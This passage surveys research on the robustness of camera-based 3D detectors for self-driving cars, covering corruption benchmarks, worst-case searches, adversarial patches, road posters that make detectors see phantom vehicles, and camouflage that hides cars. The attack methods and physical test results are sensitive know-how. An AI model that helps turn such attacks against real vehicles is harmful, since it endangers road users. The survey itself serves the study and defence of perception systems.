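Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *RoboBEV*, built a benchmark for natural corruptions, which Xie and colleagues later extended to 33 models, 30 of them camera-only. They altered all 36,114 images of the nuScenes validation set in eight ways, at three severities each, and so produced 866,736 images. The corruptions imitate:

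- light and weather, with bright, dark, fog and snow
- faults in the picture, with motion blur and colour quantisation, which stores each colour in fewer bits
- lost images, with "camera crash", where the same 2, 4 or 5 cameras stay blank throughout, and "frame lost", where each image goes missing with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

RoboBEV has two scores of its own, both based on NDS. The corruption error (CE) compares a detector with a baseline, DETR3D. The resilience rate (RR) compares a detector with itself on clean images. For corruption i and severity l, with NDS as a fraction, they are

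$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{DETR3D}}_{i,l})}, \qquad \text{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}\text{NDS}_{i,l}}{3\,\text{NDS}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Their means over the eight corruptions are mCE, where lower is better, and mRR, where higher is better.

When two detectors both do badly, corruption error obscures differences in how much of their clean NDS they keep. In snow, for example, DETR3D averages an NDS of 19.13, or 45% of its clean score, while BEVDet-R50 averages 6.25, or 17%. BEVDet's corruption error is (100 − 6.25)/(100 − 19.13), or 116%, only moderately worse than DETR3D's 100%.

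### Scores for DETR3D, PETR and BEVDet

The lower part of the table shows the percentage of its clean NDS that each detector kept under each corruption. A detector's average NDS under corruption is its clean NDS multiplied by its mRR.

| | DETR3D | PETR-R50 | PETR-VoVNet | BEVDet-R50 | BEVDet-R101 | BEVDet-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean NDS | 42.2 | 36.7 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
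| Average NDS under corruption | 29.9 | 22.5 | 29.6 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| mCE | 100.0 | 111.0 | 100.7 | 115.1 | 113.7 | 116.5 |
| mRR | 70.8 | 61.3 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Bright | 94.7 | 77.5 | 84.8 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 54.3 |
| Dark | 66.0 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 12.1 |
| Fog | 92.6 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 60.7 |
| Snow | 45.3 | 38.7 | 57.9 | 16.6 | 20.9 | 16.8 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
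| Colour quantisation | 75.2 | 67.5 | 65.2 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 56.4 |
| Camera crash | 67.7 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Frame lost | 61.7 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 52.4 |

All three transformer-based detectors have a higher mRR than any of the three versions of BEVDet. The best-matched pair is PETR-R50 and BEVDet-R50, which both use a ResNet-50 without FCOS3D pre-training and have similar clean scores. PETR-R50 keeps a larger share of its NDS under every corruption except camera crash, but its input images have four times as many pixels.

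Attention in the backbone seems to have the opposite effect. BEVDet-Tiny, with its Swin backbone, keeps only 12% of its NDS in the dark, while the two ResNet versions keep 29%.

Xie and colleagues attribute much of the difference between detectors to depth estimation and conclude that depth-free designs are more robust. However, the depth-free detectors are also the transformer-based ones, as in the study of class and position attacks, so attention could explain their greater robustness equally well.

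The ranking also depends on whether robustness is measured in absolute or relative terms. Detectors that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on corrupted ones too, but they don't necessarily keep a larger share of their clean accuracy. Sparse4D, another attention-based detector, beats DETR3D by 12 points of NDS on clean images, but its mRR is 55.0 and both average an NDS of 29.9 under corruption. A version of BEVFormer-Small that doesn't use earlier frames has the highest mRR, 76.9, but its NDS is only 26.2 on clean images and averages 20.2 under corruption, so its resilience is of little practical use.

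How much a corruption changes pixel values is a poor guide to how much it harms detection. In RoboBEV, motion blur barely alters the overall distribution of pixel values, but every detector in the table loses more than a third of its NDS. Brightening and fog alter the distribution more but usually reduce NDS less. Similarly, *RCP-Bench* (Du, 2025), a newer benchmark for vehicles that share camera data, reports that Gaussian, impulse and shot noise shift the pixel distribution least yet cause a relatively large drop in performance.

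FCOS3D isn't part of RoboBEV's main comparison, but Xie and colleagues used it to check whether their synthetic corruptions resemble real conditions. They trained it on daytime scenes and tested it on real night scenes from nuScenes. Its mAP fell from 30.5 by day to 1.6 at night, and its NDS fell from 38.7 to 8.5. Adding the synthetic corruptions to the training images raised the night scores to 2.7 mAP and 12.5 NDS, so the corruptions capture a little of the effect of real darkness. These night scores can't be compared with DETR3D's result for darkness, because DETR3D's training data included night scenes. Rain was far less harmful. An FCOS3D trained only on dry scenes scored 29.7 mAP in dry weather and 21.5 in rain.

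### Missing cameras

The three designs differ least under camera crash, where all six versions in the table keep between 63% and 68% of their NDS. As in the PETRv2 test, neighbouring views overlap too little to replace a lost view.

NDS also understates the severity of this fault. Camera crash removes 3.7 of the six cameras on average, so DETR3D must be finding fewer than two thirds of the objects, even though it keeps about two thirds of its NDS. The error terms contribute 24.9 points to its NDS on clean images. If they stayed the same under camera crash, its NDS of 28.6 would imply an mAP of only about 7.5, compared with 34.7 on clean images.

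Frame lost removes the same number of images on average but does more harm to every detector in the table. One reason is that all six images can vanish at once. At the hardest setting this happens in about a third of samples, with probability (5/6)⁶, and a detector that doesn't use earlier frames then has no images to process.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on DETR3D and BEVFormer with only some of the cameras, in two arrangements called λ and Y. The letters presumably show the directions of the remaining cameras seen from above, with one ahead and two behind for λ, and two ahead and one behind for Y.

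| Detector | NDS, all cameras | NDS, λ | NDS, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 32.0 | 30.6 |
| BEVFormer | 47.9 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

DETR3D keeps 76% and 73% of its NDS and BEVFormer keeps 77% and 74%, so BEVFormer's grid and its memory of earlier frames make almost no difference to the share it keeps. The team also split the results by truncation, or how much of an object the image borders cut off. BEVFormer's lead grows from 5.6 points for slightly truncated objects to 6.9 for heavily truncated ones in the λ arrangement, but stays at about 5 in the Y arrangement.

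Training on corrupted images helps against blur and weather but not against missing cameras. When Xie and colleagues trained DETR3D, PETR and BEVDet on RoboBEV's own corruptions, mRR rose to 85.1, 85.6 and 82.1, which nearly closed the gap between the designs. Under camera crash, DETR3D gained only 1 point of NDS, and PETR and BEVDet lost a little. Pre-training with some camera views hidden worked better, raising a PETR model from 23.5 to 27.6 NDS under the same fault. Xie and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank models trained on its corruptions, because the ranking would no longer measure the design.

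### Searching for the worst colour, position or blur

A random test might use one direction of motion blur and miss another that is much more harmful. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, presented a search for the most damaging settings of three ordinary disturbances:

| Disturbance | Limits in the main benchmark | Values to choose for six cameras |
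|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | Brightness ±0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, saturation × 0.7 to 1.3, hue ±54 degrees | 18 |
| Scaling and translation | Up to 10% of the image size | 24 |
| Motion blur | Kernel of 9 pixels, any angle and direction | 12 |

The search adjusts at most 24 numbers for a set of six images, while a pixel attack can adjust about 26 million. The search is also black-box and needs only the boxes the detector returns.

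mAP itself is hard to search on. Moving a box from 0.6 to 0.9 metres off target leaves AP unchanged at all four thresholds, so the search would get no sign of progress. Wang and colleagues therefore maximise a substitute:

$$L = \sum_{v=1}^{V}\min\Big(\min_u D(\hat y_u, y_v),\; \tau\Big)$$

V is the number of true objects, D is the ground distance between a true centre and a predicted centre of the same class, and τ is a cap on that distance. Suppose the nearest predictions to three objects are 0.4, 1.2 and 5 metres away, and the cap is 2 metres. Then L = 0.4 + 1.2 + 2 = 3.6. If a slightly different blur moves the first box to 1.4 metres from its object, L rises to 4.6, although the first two boxes still count as matches at the 2-metre threshold. Because of the cap, the search can't increase L by moving a box that is already more than 2 metres away even farther.

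Like the losses in the class and position attacks, this objective does not count false detections on empty ground. It also leaves out confidence, but in the appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues report that adding the classification score made the attack no stronger in seven of eight settings.

The search method, SimpleDIRECT, treats all permitted settings as a box with one dimension per number. It tests the centre, cuts promising regions into thirds and tests the new centres. Each region j gets the score

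$$I_j = L_j + 0.5\,\delta_j K_j$$

where L_j is the result at its centre, δ_j is its size and K_j is the steepest slope found nearby. A region with L = 3.6, a size of 1/3 and a slope of 3 scores 4.1. One with L = 3.9, a size of 1/9 and a slope of 1 scores 3.96. The first is more worth dividing, although its centre is less harmful so far. In each round the benchmark divides up to three regions, always including the largest so that no part of the box goes unexplored. It allows 2,500 queries.

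A test on five frames compares this search with simpler methods. The figures are the average number of correctly matched boxes for PETR-R50, which had 38.4 on clean images:

| Method | Colour | Scaling and translation | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength in one direction | 28.8 | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Full strength in the opposite direction | 23.4 | 21.4 | 36.2 |
| Random search | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
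| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 |

Motion blur shows the largest difference between a fixed setting and one chosen to do the most harm. PETR loses about two boxes under a fixed blur, but 17 under a blur of the same size with the worst direction for each camera. Most of this difference comes from trying many settings, since random search with up to 2,000 queries does nearly as well as SimpleDIRECT. For colour, Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the objective as it searches, found more harmful settings than SimpleDIRECT. The benchmark scores are therefore upper bounds on true worst-case performance, as they are for PGD.

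### Benchmark results

The main benchmark uses the small nuScenes-mini validation set. The table lists mAP, then NDS, for every version. PolarFormer and ORA3D are both transformer-based. PolarFormer predicts positions as an angle and a distance from the car, while ORA3D focuses on overlapping views. The numbers after PETR-VoVNet are presumably image widths in pixels.

| Detector | Clean | Colour | Scaling and translation | Motion blur |
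|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Small | 18.9 / 27.9 | 10.8 / 22.3 | 8.5 / 20.6 | 10.0 / 17.9 |
| BEVFormer-Small, earlier frames | 35.5 / 39.9 | 23.1 / 29.1 | 18.2 / 25.4 | 15.9 / 23.1 |
| BEVFormer-Base | 31.9 / 35.7 | 18.7 / 26.1 | 13.1 / 22.4 | 18.0 / 24.6 |
| BEVFormer-Base, earlier frames | 29.4 / 42.6 | 18.7 / 22.3 | 13.1 / 23.7 | 16.0 / 22.9 |
| PETR-R50 | 29.8 / 32.1 | 9.5 / 16.2 | 11.3 / 19.4 | 10.4 / 17.0 |
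| PETR-VoVNet, 800 | 34.1 / 36.3 | 15.5 / 23.4 | 6.9 / 17.7 | 1.0 / 8.1 |
| PETR-VoVNet, 1600 | 38.0 / 40.2 | 18.4 / 26.3 | 10.5 / 19.7 | 9.3 / 18.9 |
| PolarFormer-R101 | 36.7 / 40.8 | 28.2 / 32.3 | 14.9 / 26.1 | 22.9 / 32.6 |
| PolarFormer-VoVNet | 42.9 / 47.1 | 32.9 / 40.9 | 11.9 / 27.3 | 27.2 / 36.7 |
| DETR3D | 31.3 / 37.5 | 22.7 / 30.6 | 12.9 / 24.2 | 16.9 / 26.8 |
| ORA3D | 35.9 / 41.0 | 27.6 / 35.0 | 12.7 / 24.9 | 19.9 / 28.3 |
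| BEVDet | 30.0 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

DETR3D keeps 73% of its mAP under the worst colour shift found, 41% under scaling and translation, and 54% under motion blur. PETR-R50 keeps 32%, 38% and 35% respectively. The two detectors also behave quite differently under the class and position attacks.

Scaling and translation reduce every detector's mAP to 51% or less of its original value. Shifting a 1600-pixel-wide image by 10% moves its contents 160 pixels. With a focal length of 1,266 pixels, this is similar to turning the camera by about 7 degrees, apparently without updating the calibration, much as in the rotation test on PETR.

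The test was easier for the two BEVFormer models that use earlier frames than for the other models. Wang and colleagues searched for worst-case settings on the versions without earlier frames and reused the resulting images, so they did not look for settings that disrupt the use of earlier frames.

PolarFormer-VoVNet's first place is also doubtful. Its clean NDS on the full validation set is 56.2, but the version in RoboBEV scores 45.6. Xie and colleagues retrained the model for RoboBEV because the original started from a network that had already seen the validation scenes. The higher score suggests that the search used the original model.

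The study of class and position attacks lacked a clean score for comparison. DETR3D has a clean mAP of 31.3 on nuScenes-mini. If the model and subset are the same, its average of 14.5 under position attacks would be about 46% of its clean score.

### BEVDet's zeros

Wang and colleagues suggest that BEVDet's data augmentation may have made it unreliable, but they didn't train a BEVDet without augmentation to test this. BEVDet is also the only convolutional detector in the table and the only one that predicts depth, and either property could explain the result equally well.

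The explanation is also weak in itself. The lifting step undoes the image augmentation, which might leave BEVDet unprepared for a shift that the calibration doesn't reflect, but this doesn't explain a total failure under colour changes or blur. BEVDet's versions have some of the worst relative scores in RoboBEV, which contradicts the paper's claim that BEVDet has "considerable resistance" to natural corruption.

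An exact zero is suspicious whatever the cause. Zhu and colleagues' PGD attack used BEVDet's gradients and could change every pixel value by up to 8, yet BEVDet still scored 0.2 mAP. It would be surprising if choosing the direction of a 9-pixel blur did more damage. Motion blur can cause near-total failure, as PETR-VoVNet's 1.0 mAP shows, but the same model keeps 15.5 under colour shift.

Other figures in the paper also need checking. BEVFormer-Base has the same mAP with and without earlier frames in two of the three tests, which looks like a copying error, and the table of limits seems to swap the ranges for scaling and translation. For a further test on the full validation set, the team searched for settings on only two frames of each scene and reused them for the rest, which should do less harm than a separate search for every frame. Yet colour shift cut PolarFormer-VoVNet from 50.0 to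 1.9 mAP in this test, while the separate searches on nuScenes-mini had left it with 32.9.

One possible cause of the zeros is that the perturbation software passes images to BEVDet in the wrong format, for instance with the wrong size or pixel range. The code is public, so this is easy to test. With every perturbation set to zero strength, the software should reproduce BEVDet's clean mAP of 30.0. If it does, the next step would be to raise the strength gradually and see whether the score declines smoothly or drops to zero at once.

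## Patches and objects placed in the scene

A patch alters only a small area of an image, usually on an object, while pixel noise and blur alter the whole image. Within that area, the patch's pixels can take any values. A patch is a more plausible threat than noise in the camera data because someone could print it and stick it on a car. Most patch tests, however, are digital and paste the pattern into recorded images.

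A printed pattern has to work as the viewpoint changes and in every camera that sees it. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this limits an attacker, using four types of patch on the detectors they had also attacked with pixel noise:

| Patch | What one pattern has to fool | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-specific | One view of one object in one frame | Flat in the image, over the object's centre |
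| Category | Every object of one class in the dataset | Flat in the image, resized for each object |
| Sequence | One object throughout a driving scene | On the object's surfaces in 3D |
| Cross-camera | One object in one frame, seen by two cameras | On the object in 3D |

For sequence and cross-camera patches, the 3D patch was projected into each image, so its shape changes correctly with the viewing angle. Patch sizes are percentages of the object's bounding rectangle, presumably by area. On a car that fills 120 × 80 pixels, a square 5% patch would be about 22 pixels wide.

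### A different ranking when the patch stays fixed

The table gives mAP followed by NDS on the nuScenes validation set, with 5% patches and white-box access:

| Detector | Clean | Frame-specific | Category | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 / 37.7 | 8.4 / 16.2 | 14.5 / 22.2 | 11.9 / 20.6 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 / 37.2 | 3.0 / 7.9 | 3.6 / 15.4 | 3.8 / 12.7 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 / 40.4 | 4.3 / 9.1 | 8.3 / 20.4 | 6.3 / 17.7 |
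| DETR3D | 34.7 / 42.2 | 6.0 / 16.8 | 15.5 / 29.5 | 16.3 / 28.3 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 / 47.9 | 4.9 / 15.9 | 19.8 / 35.9 | 18.8 / 35.0 |

FCOS3D has the highest mAP with frame-specific patches, as it did under PGD, but both transformer-based detectors overtake it with sequence patches. DETR3D then keeps 47% of its clean mAP and FCOS3D 40%, so DETR3D's lead isn't just due to its higher clean score. In NDS, DETR3D leads FCOS3D by 0.6 points with frame-specific patches and by 7.7 with sequence patches.

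The category results show the same pattern but are less reliable. FCOS3D's scores are identical for 5% and 10% patches, which is probably a copying error. DETR3D leads FCOS3D by 6.4 mAP points with 1% category patches and by 4.1 points with 2% patches.

DETR3D and BEVFormer appear more vulnerable than FCOS3D when judged by frame-specific mAP alone, but less vulnerable under sequence patches, with the same models and data. The sequence patches are closer to what an attacker could do on a road, because a printed patch can't change between frames.

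An attacker can never do better with a fixed patch δ than with a new patch for every frame. If L_t is the loss in frame t,

$$\max_{\delta}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(\delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{\delta_t}L_t(\delta_t)$$

The gap between the effects of frame-specific and fixed patches can differ between detectors. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same two frames. For detector A, each frame has its own most harmful pattern, which raises the loss by 6 in that frame and has no effect in the other. For detector B, the same pattern is most harmful in both frames and raises the loss by 4 in each. With frame-specific patches, the average increase is 6 for A and 4 for B, so A is more vulnerable. With a fixed patch, the average increase is 3 for A and 4 for B, so B is more vulnerable.

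DETR3D and BEVFormer resemble detector A. Their mAP is 10.3 and 13.9 points higher with sequence patches than with frame-specific ones, while the three convolutional detectors gain at most 3.5 points. This may be because convolution responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, whereas DETR3D and BEVFormer sample features at positions that shift relative to the object as it moves. No one has tested this, and both detectors also have convolutional backbones.

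Sequence patches also differ from frame-specific ones in placement, but placement probably isn't the main cause. Category patches lie flat in the image, as frame-specific ones do, yet they too leave DETR3D and BEVFormer with much higher mAP than frame-specific patches do. The lack of a control with random patches is a more serious gap. Such a control would show how much accuracy each detector loses simply because a patch hides part of the object.

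### Memory of earlier frames is not the whole explanation

Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's advantage over DETR3D under category and sequence patches to its memory of earlier frames. This memory may explain part of BEVFormer's 2.5-point lead in mAP under sequence patches, but even without it, BEVFormer has a higher NDS than DETR3D under these patches. Memory also can't explain why DETR3D overtakes FCOS3D, because DETR3D has none.

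Image size doesn't explain DETR3D's lead over FCOS3D either, since both receive full-size images, but it does affect BEVDet and BEVDepth. Retraining them on 1408 × 512 images raised NDS under 5% sequence patches from 12.7 to 18.9 for BEVDet and from 17.7 to 20.5 for BEVDepth. BEVDepth then nearly matches FCOS3D, but both retrained models remain far behind DETR3D, which scores 28.3.

The remaining possible explanations are attention, or the longer training and colour augmentation that DETR3D and BEVFormer received. Such training could plausibly help against a fixed patch, which is less finely tuned to any one image and so slightly more like an ordinary disturbance.

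### Patches that two cameras see

Cross-camera patches give a different ranking. The attacker can choose a new pattern for every frame, but the same pattern has to work in two cameras. The scores below cover only objects in the overlap between cameras:

| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, 5% patch | mAP, 10% patch | NDS, clean | NDS, 5% patch | NDS, 10% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 21.3 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
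| BEVDet | 19.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| BEVDepth | 23.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 37.7 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| DETR3D | 27.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 39.1 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| BEVFormer | 29.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 45.0 | 14.8 | 9.6 |

FCOS3D keeps 61% of its mAP with a 5% patch, while none of the other four detectors keeps more than 19%. FCOS3D processes each camera separately, so an object visible in two cameras can still be detected if either prediction is good. The other four combine the cameras into one result, so the attacker only has to spoil that result.

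Zhu and colleagues say that detectors with a BEV grid do worse here than those without one. This is true for NDS, the only metric their main text gives, but not for mAP, where DETR3D, which has no grid, scores lower than BEVDepth and BEVFormer, which have one. The cross-camera results therefore fit better with FCOS3D benefiting from processing cameras separately than with the grid being the main weakness.

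### Frame-specific patches with a different loss

Xie and colleagues also attacked their detectors with patches optimised for individual frames, using the same class and position losses as for pixel noise. The table shows mAP, then NDS, averaged over several patch sizes on the small nuScenes subset:

| Detector | Class attack | Position attack |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 5.4 / 12.3 | 8.0 / 13.0 |
| BEVDet-R101 | 4.0 / 11.8 | 10.9 / 15.6 |
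| BEVDepth-R101 | 5.8 / 13.0 | 14.1 / 17.5 |
| DETR3D | 6.6 / 18.0 | 16.6 / 20.3 |
| PETR-R50 | 3.4 / 8.9 | 9.1 / 13.3 |
| PETR-VoVNet | 5.1 / 13.5 | 9.9 / 15.5 |
| BEVFormer-Base, no earlier frames | 7.1 / 17.8 | 15.6 / 19.1 |

Here DETR3D has a higher mAP than FCOS3D even though the patches are frame-specific, so their ranking depends on more than whether a patch stays fixed. The attack loss is another likely factor, because Zhu and colleagues' loss also rewards false detections on empty ground. PETR again does worse than DETR3D in both versions and under both attacks.

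### Patches trained on another detector

For their black-box test, Xie and colleagues trained one universal patch per detector, meant to work on every object. It should make the detector classify cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. They then pasted each patch into new scenes and ran all the detectors on them. Their control was a random pattern of the same size, which hides just as much of the object. The table gives mAP, with the attacked detector at the top of each column:

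| Patch trained on | FCOS3D | PGD-Det | BEVDet | DETR3D | PETR-R50 | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pattern) | 23.8 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| FCOS3D | 7.2 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 22.7 | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| PGD-Det | 10.7 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 23.6 |
| PETR-R50 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 12.6 | 26.1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| DETR3D | 19.4 | 22.2 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| BEVFormer | 21.0 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
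| BEVDet | 23.3 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 28.1 | 24.2 | 27.6 |

The patch trained on FCOS3D lowers PETR's mAP from 25.2 to 6.8 (a 73% loss) and DETR3D's from 30.1 to 22.7 (25%). BEVFormer loses 22% and BEVDet 47%. Transformer-based detectors are therefore both the most affected (PETR) and the least affected (DETR3D and BEVFormer).

Zhu and colleagues found that pixel noise transfers better between similar architectures. Patches for FCOS3D and PGD-Det fit this pattern, since each model's patch does a lot of harm to the other. PETR and DETR3D don't fit it, since each model's patch lowers the other's mAP by only 13%. A shared backbone doesn't explain the results either. FCOS3D's patch harms DETR3D far less than it harms PETR-R50, even though DETR3D's backbone started from FCOS3D's weights and PETR-R50's smaller backbone did not. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because noise built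 for one image and a patch meant for all images may exploit different weaknesses.

Several patches in the table barely affect the detector they were trained on. DETR3D's own patch lowers its mAP from 30.1 to 28.0, and BEVDet's lowers its mAP from 19.2 to 17.6. FCOS3D's patch harms every other detector in the table more than that detector's own patch does, except for a near-tie on PGD-Det. An attacker with white-box access to those detectors could have found the same pattern, so the optimisation evidently stopped well short of the worst patch. Xie and colleagues conclude that patches from BEVDet and BEVDepth transfer poorly, but a patch that barely affects its own detector would be expected to have little effect on others.

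This also weakens the evidence from Zhu and colleagues' category and sequence patches, because they too trained each patch on the detector under attack. If fixed patches are hard to optimise on DETR3D and BEVFormer, these detectors may look more robust than they are, and a patch trained on FCOS3D might have reduced their accuracy more.

Xie and colleagues also tested the PGD-Det patch from nuScenes on KITTI, which has different cameras and scenes. On KITTI's easy objects, PGD-Det's score fell from 64.4 to 53.6 with a random patch and to 44.2 with the trained patch. More than half of the drop with the trained patch therefore came from covering part of the object.

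### Posters that create a vehicle

The patches described so far mostly make a detector miss or misclassify real objects. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) instead tested a flat poster on the road that makes the detector report a vehicle where there is none, which could trigger emergency braking. Their method, AdvRoad, produces posters that resemble the road surface, so human drivers are less likely to notice them.

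The main test used posters of 2 × 4 metres, digitally inserted into nuScenes images at 2,000 positions 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attack succeeded if the detector predicted a vehicle within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table gives success rates in percent. The "unconstrained" poster comes from an earlier method that does not limit how conspicuous the pattern is.

| Detector | Random pattern | Photo of a vehicle | AdvRoad | Unconstrained |
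|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet, Swin-Tiny | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-Tiny | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 82.6 |
| BEVFormer, Swin-Tiny | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 83.9 |

Without a poster, the rate was at most 1.5%. The photo of a vehicle is a strong baseline because it actually shows a car. AdvRoad beats it by only 4 points on BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50.

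BEVFormer produces fewer ghost vehicles than BEVDet with the same backbone, for every type of poster. This is weak evidence for lifting by attention, because this small BEVFormer also receives larger images and has a lower mAP on clean data. Wang and colleagues counted boxes with a confidence above 0.1, and a detector that generally assigns lower confidence scores would produce fewer ghosts at any fixed threshold. Attention in the backbone has no consistent effect. The Swin versions are less affected by AdvRoad than the ResNet versions but slightly more affected by the unconstrained poster.

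In a black-box test, posters transferred better between detectors with the same lifting method. Within the BEVDet family, the success rate was at least 8.5%. Posters made on BEVFormer sometimes reached only 2.4% against BEVDet models, close to the rate without a poster. A shared backbone also improved transfer. Posters made on BEVDet with Swin-Tiny reached 25.5% on BEVDet4D with the same backbone and 10.5% on the ResNet-50 version. These results agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding about similar architectures.

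Two defences worked better against the unconstrained poster than against AdvRoad. Fine-tuning the detectors on images with posters cut the success rate of the unconstrained poster to below 2%, but that of AdvRoad only to about 20%, probably because AdvRoad's posters vary and blend into the road. A separate network that finds and masks posters lowered the success rate on BEVDet from 91.0% to 19.7% for the unconstrained poster and from 62.6% to 32.4% for AdvRoad.

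For a physical test, the team trained a detector for their own front camera and placed a printed poster on the ground. The attack succeeded in 49.4% of 344 trials in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. They report no results for a random pattern or vehicle photo in these conditions, so it is hard to judge how much of the effect came from the adversarial design. The test also doesn't compare architectures.

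### Camouflage over a whole vehicle

A patch on one side of a car is invisible from the other side. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, therefore tested BEVCA, a pattern that covers the whole vehicle. They optimised it on BEVFormer-Base and then used it against other models.

The first tests took place in the driving simulator CARLA, after brief fine-tuning to adapt the models to simulated images. The scores are average precision (AP) for the target car. CNCA, the strongest baseline on most of the models, is a camouflage designed to fool 2D detectors.

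| Detector | Normal paint | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base (white-box) | 61.8 | 56.7 | 19.1 |
| BEVFormer-Small | 72.1 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| BEVFormer-Tiny | 51.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 |

The comparison favours BEVCA because Lyu and colleagues used the published baseline textures without optimising them for 3D detectors. All the 3D detectors in the simulation are versions of BEVFormer, so the black-box results for 3D detection show transfer only between closely related models. The pattern did transfer to models that mark vehicle areas on a map, lowering the score of Lift-Splat-Shoot from 50.9 to 25.3.

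The camouflage's success also depended strongly on the viewpoint. Across 24 combinations of distance and direction, AP on BEVFormer-Base ranged from 0.1 to 64.1, compared with 61.8 for a normally painted car. A low average AP can therefore include viewpoints from which the camouflage has no effect.

A control experiment by Lyu and colleagues is relevant to Zhu and colleagues' argument that redundant features make a BEV grid vulnerable. When the attack loss covered BEVFormer's whole grid, AP barely changed, at 61.2. When it covered only the area around the car, AP fell to 19.1. Including the rest of the grid evidently weakened this attack. The result doesn't rule out Zhu and colleagues' explanation, because they studied false boxes on empty ground, while Lyu and colleagues were trying to hide a real car.

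For the physical test, the team covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and recorded it with six cameras arranged as on nuScenes. The success rate is the percentage of cars that the detector found with normal paint but not with the camouflage:

| Detector | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-Base (white-box) | 30.0 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer-Small | 29.5 | 47.0 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
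| BEVDet-R50, class-balanced training | 35.0 | 42.1 |

BEVDet-R50 was more vulnerable than BEVFormer-Base, even though the pattern was optimised on BEVFormer-Base. But training BEVDet with more balanced classes lowered its rate by 22 points, putting it below both BEVFormer models. Training can therefore matter more than the choice between these two architectures.

"Not found" can also mean that the box is in the wrong place, because a detection had to overlap the true box by at least 50%. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box shifted by more than 1.5 metres along the car's length fails this requirement, though nuScenes would still count it as a match at the 2-metre threshold if the shift were under 2 metres. The test also had no control with an unusual but non-adversarial paint pattern, so the results can't distinguish the adversarial effect from the effect of an unfamiliar-looking car.

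Fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged samples as a defence raised AP in the simulator from 19.1 to 61.5 for BEVFormer-Base, but only from 38.1 to 41.6 for BEVFormer-Tiny. The test used the same camouflage, so it doesn't show whether the retrained detectors would resist a new pattern. JPEG compression, which removes fine image detail, lowered AP under attack further, from 19.1 to 11.3 at the strongest setting, while AP for normal paint hardly changed.

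### Objects that stay in place over time

In their final report on camera–lidar driving systems, Xie and colleagues examined how attacks on detectors affected driving. They ran all their tests in the CARLA simulator, using BEVDet, BEVDet4D, BEVFormer and DAL, which combines cameras with lidar. Attacks often transferred between architectures, and adding lidar gave only limited protection. In one run, an attack made a car invisible to the detector, and the vehicle under test crashed.

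*AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that aim to hide a stationary object, a traffic cone, from a detector that also uses earlier frames. Evidence of the cone from those frames can survive an attack on the current view. This aim differs from that of SABER, where the placed object disrupts the detection of other vehicles.

The tests were digital and white-box. Cui and colleagues inserted the cone into nuScenes recordings, at 919 positions in 436 scenes, and kept it fixed in the world as the car moved. They optimised its appearance separately for BEVFormer and for two detectors that also use lidar, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. For the two lidar detectors, they also changed the cone's shape slightly. The baselines included an earlier attack that alters an object's shape to fool cameras and lidar together, and the same procedure as AdvMTO with a different 3D representation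 of the cone. AdvMTO lowered all three detectors' confidence in the cone by a larger share than the same procedure did with the other representation.

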